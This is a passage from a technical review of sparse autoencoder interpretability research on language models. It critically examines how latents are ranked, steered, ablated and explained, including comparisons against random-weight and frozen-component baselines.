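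These rates also cover a small part of the ranking. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per SAE (4,490 in total) exceeded the study's enrichment threshold of 4, and the researchers ablated only 13 percent of them. The ablated latents had a typical enrichment of about 55, so the study has no results for moderately enriched latents or for those below the threshold.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a latent has no effect. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers used the model's gradients to calculate directions that should affect each concept, then ablated them. The test detected 90 percent of these directions in Pythia-160M but only 7 percent in one layer of Pythia-410M, where most of the ablations hurt other predictions more than the intended one. For Pythia-160M alone, 40 percent of the enriched latents passed and none of the controls did.

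The results also depended on the type of intervention. When the researchers activated each latent in places where it was normally inactive, 65 percent of the 405 helped the model predict their concept. This included 100 of the 222 latents that had failed under ablation, which could therefore be false negatives, and 70 percent of all latents passed at least one of the two tests. However, the activation test had no matched controls, so some of the effects it found may not be specific to the concept.

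### Swapping in latents from just below the cut-off

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested sets that combined the top 50 latents with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, using 32 such sets for each score and task. Some of them steered better than the top 100. This suggests that rank does not closely track steering effect, because if it did, replacing top latents with lower-ranked ones should make steering worse.

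This is weaker evidence than it seems. About half of the random draws would come from ranks 50 to 100, so a mixed set shares about 75 of its 100 latents with the original. The best of 32 sets would also look good by luck. Even if all the sets were equally effective, it would exceed the average by about two percentage points if the measured success rates had a standard deviation of one point. The researchers would have to retest the winning sets on new prompts to show that they were better.

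A later comparison in the same paper is more informative. The researchers' own method starts with highly ranked "core" latents and adds latents with similar directions, drawn from a pool twice the size of the final set. It adds them because an SAE may split one concept among several latents, some of which score low. Added latents that are less similar to the core ones get less weight. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B produced non-toxic text under each way of choosing latents, for four ranking scores.

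| Latents used | Difference in means | Firing frequency | High on both | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 68.6% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| Core only | 65.6% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Core plus random from pool | 67.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Core plus similar from pool | 70.2% | 67.7% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Ten times as many top-ranked | 66.2% | 64.8% | 65.8% | 69.1% |

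Filling the set with random latents from the pool was worse than using the top-ranked ones for all four scores, by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points, so higher-ranked latents were better on average, even near the cut-off. Adding similar latents was better than using the top-ranked set by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Some lower-ranked latents seem useful, but a researcher needs a second criterion to find them.

The gains are small, and the exact figures are doubtful because the paper's main results give different success rates for the same model and task, with gains from similar latents ranging from 0.02 to 4.2 points. The method helped in all 24 combinations of model, task and score in those results, with a median gain of 1.2 points. The researchers used validation performance to choose the number of similar latents for each task, which may account for some of the gain.

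Using ten times as many latents did not help either. In a separate test with sets of 100 to 1,500 latents, success generally rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. This is consistent with a tail containing many latents with weak or opposing effects. The tail could still contain a few strong latents, since combining them with a thousand others in one steering vector could easily hide their effect.

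### How attribution accumulates down the list

Attribution estimates each latent's contribution from gradients, so it can be used to measure how much of the total attribution lies below any cut-off. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured this in a version of GPT-2 Small with an SAE of 12,288 latents. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. On the relevant tokens, 1,612 latents were active.

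Elimadi ranked the latents by the size of their attribution and counted how many it took to reach 50, 80 and 90 percent of the total attribution. Subtracting each count from the next gives the share of latents in each band.

| Rank | Share of total attribution | Average per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–48 | 50% | 1.04% |
| 49–193 | 30% | 0.21% |
| 194–343 | 10% | 0.07% |
| 344–1,612 | 10% | 0.008% |

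Attribution is thus heavily concentrated near the top. An average latent in the first band has about 130 times the attribution of an average latent in the last. The top 3 percent of latents held half the total attribution, and the top 21 percent held nine-tenths. Any sorted list looks somewhat concentrated, but if the values were normally distributed noise, it would take 24 percent of the latents to reach half the total and 65 percent to reach nine-tenths. Proportions were similar on a second task, naming a year later than a given one, where 14 of 563 active latents held half the attribution and 90 held nine-tenths.

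A top set of 100 latents would still leave out between 20 and 39 percent of the total attribution in the name task. Attribution falls with rank, so the first 100 must account for at least 61 percent, but they account for less than 80 percent.

Elimadi added up absolute values to get these percentages, so they are not shares of the model's performance. If one latent raises the score for the right name by 2 and another lowers it by 2, they add 4 to the total attribution even though their effects on the score cancel. Each attribution is also an estimate for a single latent, so the sum may not match the effect of removing many at once.

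Elimadi ran a test of that kind on the model's own components, without the SAE. Elimadi ranked 32,491 connections between attention heads and other components by attribution, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their values from a prompt with the two names swapped. Keeping the top 1,000 connections recovered 85 percent of the model's performance. Reaching 90 percent took 4,000, and 95 percent took 16,000, about half of all connections. These are the smallest sizes tested that reached each level, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

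A version of the model trained to resist adversarial attacks needed only 2,000 connections for 95 percent, though it needed more than the standard model for 70 percent. Connections and latents are different units, but the result shows that components with tiny individual scores can matter collectively, and that their importance varies between models trained from the same starting point.

### What steering the top 50 showed

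Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered all 50 of the top latents in their ranking for introspective answers. The highest scores in that ranking had passed a permutation test. Suppressing the first-ranked latent in Qwen3-1.7B cut the share of introspective answers with philosophical vocabulary from 93 to 9 percent, and amplifying it put such words into most answers about recipes, engines and tyres. Suppressing the top latents in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B also reduced those models' introspective vocabulary.

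The screen of all 50 latents tested only how often steering replaces a latent's usual behaviour with a different but coherent one. The idea came from results for the "AI self-disclaimer" latent. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the latent cut this to 3 percent, but amplifying it also reduced disclaimers, to 34 percent at medium strength and zero at high strength. At medium strength the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, though most of those answers were repetitive.

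Across 12,000 completions at five strengths, the screen flagged one latent, ranked 39th, and the researchers rejected it because its steered answers were repetitive nonsense. They classified 11 other latents as causing breakdown and 38 as having a steady effect or none. Those 38 include both latents that steer well and latents that do nothing, so the screen cannot show how causal effect changes from rank 1 to rank 50.

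It is also weak evidence that coherent switches are rare. The screen missed the self-disclaimer latent because it required the latent's typical vocabulary to become less common, and here that vocabulary became more common. Qwen's text was also already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. In Gemma, a similar latent produced a clear switch. Moderately suppressing it raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6 to 100 percent, and 89 percent of those answers showed no sign of repetition.

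### Latents that matter only together

All these tests can miss latents that substitute for one another. Suppose a model writes a normal recipe as long as at least one of three latents is active. Ablating any one of them alone changes nothing, so each gets an ablation score of zero and ranks at the bottom, even though ablating all three ruins the recipe. Testing every latent in the dictionary one at a time would therefore miss all three.

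Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a possible case of latents whose effects appear only when several are suppressed together. They took Qwen's philosophy, self-disclaimer and "wonder/cosmos" latents, whose directions are nearly perpendicular, and subtracted each from the activations at every token. At a strength of 500, suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre instructions intact, and suppressing two left most of them readable. Suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with invented words and codes, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

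Three directions together make a larger push than one, so the researchers also compared them with single latents and random directions in the activation space, using pushes of similar size. The table shows how often each produced damaged text. The damage was placeholder codes for Qwen and mainly repeated words in practical answers for the other models.

| Model | Three latents together | One latent, similar push | Random directions |
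|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.3% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

Random directions did far less damage of these kinds, so the size of the push cannot explain the results. In Qwen, five other sets of three latents, matched for size, also produced no placeholder text in 360 completions. But those sets did cause repetition and other faults, and random directions in Qwen caused more repetition than the chosen three latents (8.5 versus 4.2 percent), so the chosen latents stood out for the kind of damage they did rather than the amount.

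The evidence for a joint effect is weaker. Three latents did more damage than one in every model, but the 95 percent intervals overlap in all three models. In Gemma, the push on one latent was about 16 percent stronger than the joint push, which slightly biases the comparison against a joint effect. In Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the extra damage from suppressing three latents comes from the size of the push. The clearest joint effect came from amplification in Qwen, where three latents put philosophical words into 89 percent of practical answers, compared with 56 percent for one latent at a similar push.

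Subtracting the directions of all three latents breaks the model's recipes, and the researchers call the latents "jointly necessary" for grounded text. But subtracting a direction pushes the model the opposite way along it, which is a stronger intervention than ablating a latent by setting it to zero. The researchers chose these latents because they fire on introspective answers, so the latents are probably almost inactive on recipes, and ablating them there would change little. The researchers would have to ablate the latents to show that recipes depend on them.

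All three latents also ranked in the top 50, so any conclusion about the tail is an inference. It is a reasonable inference because backup does not require a high score, and latents with the same function could each have a small activation difference and a small ablation effect. Testing latents one at a time would then understate the tail's effect. It can also overstate the importance of top-ranked latents, as with the cancelling latents in GPT-2.

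Researchers could look for both problems by ablating all the latents in a rank band at once. Suppose ablating any one of the 400 latents at ranks 101 to 500 raises the prediction loss by 0.001 nats, too little to detect. If the effects add up, ablating all 400 would raise the loss by 0.4 nats. A much larger rise would suggest that the latents compensate for each other when only one is removed. A much smaller rise would suggest that their separate effects partly cancel.

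## Whether explanations hold for latents chosen without ranking

A latent can strongly affect a model's behaviour even if nobody can say what it responds to. Papers about SAEs often illustrate a dictionary with a few latents that have clear meanings, and readers may assume the rest are just as clear. To check this, researchers have to explain latents they did not pick for their clarity and test the explanations.

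Researchers usually automate both writing an explanation and testing it. One language model is given texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation, such as "words for family members". Another model uses only the explanation to predict where the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the model estimates how strongly each text activates the latent. In detection, it predicts whether a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The paper found that most of the variation in scores comes from choices of procedure, so a 0.8 from one study may not mean the same as a 0.8 from another.

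### Three ways to choose the latents

Explanation scores for a top set describe only that set, while those for a uniform random sample describe the typical latent. Researchers can also pick a random token and then one of the latents active on it, which favours latents that fire often. This shows how clear the active latents are when someone reads an ordinary text. If $s_i$ is a latent's explanation score and $r_i$ is the share of tokens on which it fires, the uniform and frequency-weighted averages over $m$ latents are

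$$\bar s_{\mathrm{uniform}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar s_{\mathrm{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 990 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens and have an explanation score of 0.9, and ten that each fire on 30 percent of tokens and have a score of 0.5. The uniform average is $(990 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5)/1000 \approx 0.90$. Over 1,000 tokens, the 990 rare latents fire about 990 times in total and the ten frequent ones fire about 3,000 times, so the frequency-weighted average is $(990 \times 0.9 + 3000 \times 0.5)/3990 \approx 0.60$. The weighted average is lower because about three-quarters of the activations come from the ten latents that are hardest to explain.

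The average for a top-ranked set depends on whether the ranking score favours clear latents. Activation strength seems to favour them, at least in image models. *From What to How* (2025) studied SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A latent's clarity correlated more closely with its average activation on the five images that activated it most than with its firing rate or its average activation over the whole dataset. The clarity measure used only the 20 images that activated each latent most, so it does not cover weaker activations.

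### The case for weighting by frequency

In the research update *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for the frequency-weighted average because getting rid of an unclear latent matters more if it fires often. They imagine an SAE that uses a small group of latents to reproduce the whole activation vector and uses the rest to detect specific pairs of adjacent words. With 2,304 latents in the small group and 131,072 in total, 98 percent of the dictionary would be easy to explain but would add nothing to what the other 2 percent already supplied.

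Smith and colleagues then compared several types of SAE, each with about 131,000 latents, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the frequency-weighted averages fell for nearly every type as the number of active latents per token rose. In the SAEs they examined by firing rate, latents that fired more often also had lower explanation scores. An earlier evaluation in *Gemma Scope* (2024), which used human raters as well as automatic explanations, had found little difference between three types of SAE. Smith and colleagues say that their earlier work sampled latents uniformly and left out the rarest ones, which may have hidden differences among the frequent latents.

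They also trained a version of JumpReLU with an extra penalty on latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. The penalty removed most such latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. This version tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU when they weighted latents by frequency. They are unsure whether this is an improvement, because the penalty may simply split one unclear latent into several rarer ones that are just as unclear. Frequency weighting partly guards against this. If a latent that scores 0.5 and fires on 30 percent of tokens became ten that each score 0.5 and fire on 3 percent, the weighted average would stay the same. A higher average therefore means the new latents are easier to describe, though they could still be further from what the model represents.

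Frequency weighting has the opposite weakness to uniform sampling, because it can hide poor explanations of rare latents. If the scores of all 990 rare latents in the example dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the uniform average would fall by 0.4 and the weighted average by only 0.1. A latent for a rare but dangerous topic would barely affect the weighted average. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, which seems right, but plotting scores against firing rate would be even better.

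### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, often using 10 percent as the threshold. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in their GPT-2 SAEs by hand. The two densest had clear meanings. One fired more strongly towards the end of a text, and the other towards the beginning.

The third densest latent was much less clear. It had an activation of about 14.7 on the first token of a text and fired more weakly on later tokens, where its activations looked uninterpretable. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up only 1.6 percent of all tokens. The latent fired on about 30 percent, so roughly 95 percent of its activations must have come from later tokens. Another latent was active on about 20 percent of tokens. Its top examples were mostly repetitive sequences, such as lists of dates or chess moves,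 but a random sample of its activations seemed unrelated to repetition.

Gao and colleagues suspected that some dense latents came from imperfect training, since they often found pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the model's activations every direction that its dense latents covered, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Dense latents therefore come from something in the model's activations. The opposite pairs also have a natural explanation. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of one direction.

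Sun and colleagues sorted many of the dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which affect how certain the model is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
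| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

The context-binding latents show that a latent can have a function and still get a low explanation score. The usual scoring methods rely on a single description of each latent, and no single description of these would be correct in every text. In one text, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a judge model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. These figures cover the 11 pairs with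 the best steering results, so they are not typical of dense latents.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. A low score for a dense latent could therefore mean either that the latent is meaningless or that the explanation is bad.

Uniform samples contain too few dense latents to settle this. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 alphabet latents made up 20 percent of the dense latents, which implies about 105 in total. An average token would activate at least ten of them. But a uniform sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would include only one or two, and other layers have fewer dense latents. Researchers could instead draw equal numbers of latents from several ranges of firing rate.

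### Strong and weak activations

As with the repetition latent, an explaining model that reads only a latent's strongest examples may describe only a small part of what the latent does. For example, a latent might fire on all formal writing but most strongly on contracts. Its top 20 examples might all be contracts, and an explanation based on them would fail on letters and reports. A scorer that tested the explanation only on the strongest examples would miss the mistake.

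Weak activations can also be side effects of other latents, because the directions in a dictionary overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, an activation of 50 along one puts a component of 5 along the other. A latent with a low threshold may then fire on text unrelated to its main pattern. Gao and colleagues suggest that such interference causes the first-token latent's weaker activations.

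Researchers test an explanation across activation levels by sorting a latent's activating examples by strength, dividing them into groups such as tenths, and scoring the explanation on examples from each group. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that, for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 latents, explanations scored significantly better when they were written from examples spread over all activation levels than when they were written from the strongest examples alone.

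A low score on weak examples could still come from a poor explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this problem with an intruder test, in which a person or model has to find the one example that does not activate the latent among several that do. On the strongest examples, people were right 78 percent of the time. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but stayed well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable latents, it mostly stayed above 75 percent.

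On average, weak activations therefore carry some of the same meaning as strong ones, though less clearly. This may depend on the model. Gao and colleagues found most of their GPT-2 latents interpretable even on random activations, but reported that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, mixed unrelated meanings.

All these tests start from texts that activate the latent, so they can miss similar texts that don't activate it. Suppose a latent fires on half of all sentences about dogs and on no others, and 1 percent of sentences are about dogs. A test uses 50 sentences that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Only about 0.5 percent of inactive sentences are about dogs, so the explanation "dogs" would be right for more than 99 percent of the test sentences on average, even though the latent doesn't fire on half of all sentences about dogs.

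Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same meaning as a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity, meaning how often latents fired on the new texts, fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of SAE. A high score on an ordinary detection test therefore shows that the explanation fits the texts where the latent fires, but not that the latent fires on everything the explanation describes.

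### Autoencoders with random parts

Even an accurate explanation may describe something that the SAE did not have to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by keeping parts of an SAE at or near random values and training the rest. In the Frozen Decoder version, every latent keeps a random direction. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8. In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

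The researchers drew 200 non-dead latents at random from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of them did, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma-2-2B, latents from a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and those from its Soft-Frozen Decoder version scored 0.88 (the paper's summary gives 0.87 for the baselines). If scores within each sample had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of this difference would be 0.01, so the trained SAE is probably slightly better.

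I don't think the 0.88 shows that random latents are as explainable as learned ones. A cosine limit of 0.8 still allows a good deal of learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. More importantly, the explanation test depends only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and in this version the encoder is free to learn.

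The Frozen Encoder is a better control for explanation scores, and its latents did much worse. Only about 30 percent scored above 0.7, so their average cannot have been higher than $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$. But showcased examples can still mislead, because 30 percent of a dictionary of 73,728 latents is about 22,000, and a researcher could display only the clearest of these. The paper's examples of clear latents from the partly random SAEs include one for words about kindness and one for deadlines and future events.

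The accuracy of the best latent for a known concept also overstates what the SAE learned in training. In a test called sparse probing, the researchers took each concept, such as positive sentiment, and chose the latent whose mean activation differed most between texts with and without it. They then used that latent to classify new texts. It was right 72 percent of the time in the trained SAE and 64 percent in the Frozen Encoder version. Since guessing gives 50 percent, random firing patterns were enough to produce more than half of the top latent's advantage over chance.

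Trained SAEs did better than the baselines on some of the other measures, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" them there. Over three training runs, the trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on a test of editing facts. Three runs are too few to reliably detect small differences, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. The explanation scores come from a single run. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend reporting the gap between the trained SAE and each baseline.

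### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector at every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They scored explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

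The score curves for trained and random models were similar, and both were far better than the control's. A random model has learned nothing about language, but each occurrence of a word such as "trainers" starts as the same vector, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to assign the word a latent. In one untrained model, the strongest examples for one latent all contained "trainers". Such a latent is easy to explain, and the explanation can be correct.

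Suppose 90 percent of latents from a trained model pass an explanation test, and 85 percent of latents from a model with random weights also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects something the model learned by only $0.90/0.85 \approx 1.06$. Passing is good evidence that a latent's activity follows a pattern people can describe, but very weak evidence that training produced the pattern or that the model uses it. Many of the token-driven latents in the reasoning study could also have accurate explanations, if those explanations named the cue word instead of reasoning.

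Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Among the latents they plotted for the largest model, only those from the trained version could respond to many different tokens and still have explanations that scored well. Researchers who offer explanation scores as evidence of abstract concepts could therefore also report token spread and run the same procedure on a random model.

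### How defenders of SAEs reply

Heap and colleagues provide part of the defence themselves. They leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average explanation scores do not reveal such a difference. The gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Encoder supports this defence, because it appears even on the explanation test.

In the DeepMind update, Smith and colleagues found that classifiers built on a few latents were worse than an ordinary linear classifier at recognising harmful requests, especially on new kinds of prompts, and their team lowered the priority of SAE research. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might fail such a test. Marks treats SAEs as a clustering tool whose clusters have a rough connection to the model's mechanisms,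 and expects that if interpretability is useful at all, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful.

One example is a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers can read the explanations, find the latents that seem to respond to gender, and remove them without examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task is easier than it first seemed.

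The random baselines, which Marks was not addressing, weaken the case for this use less than they weaken a claim to have found the model's own concepts. If someone uses an SAE to sort texts, a latent that detects "trainers" may be useful even if a random model would have produced one too. Removing latents from a trained model also tests their explanations in a way that a high score alone does not. If the supposed gender latents tracked something else, removing them would leave the classifier's bias in place.
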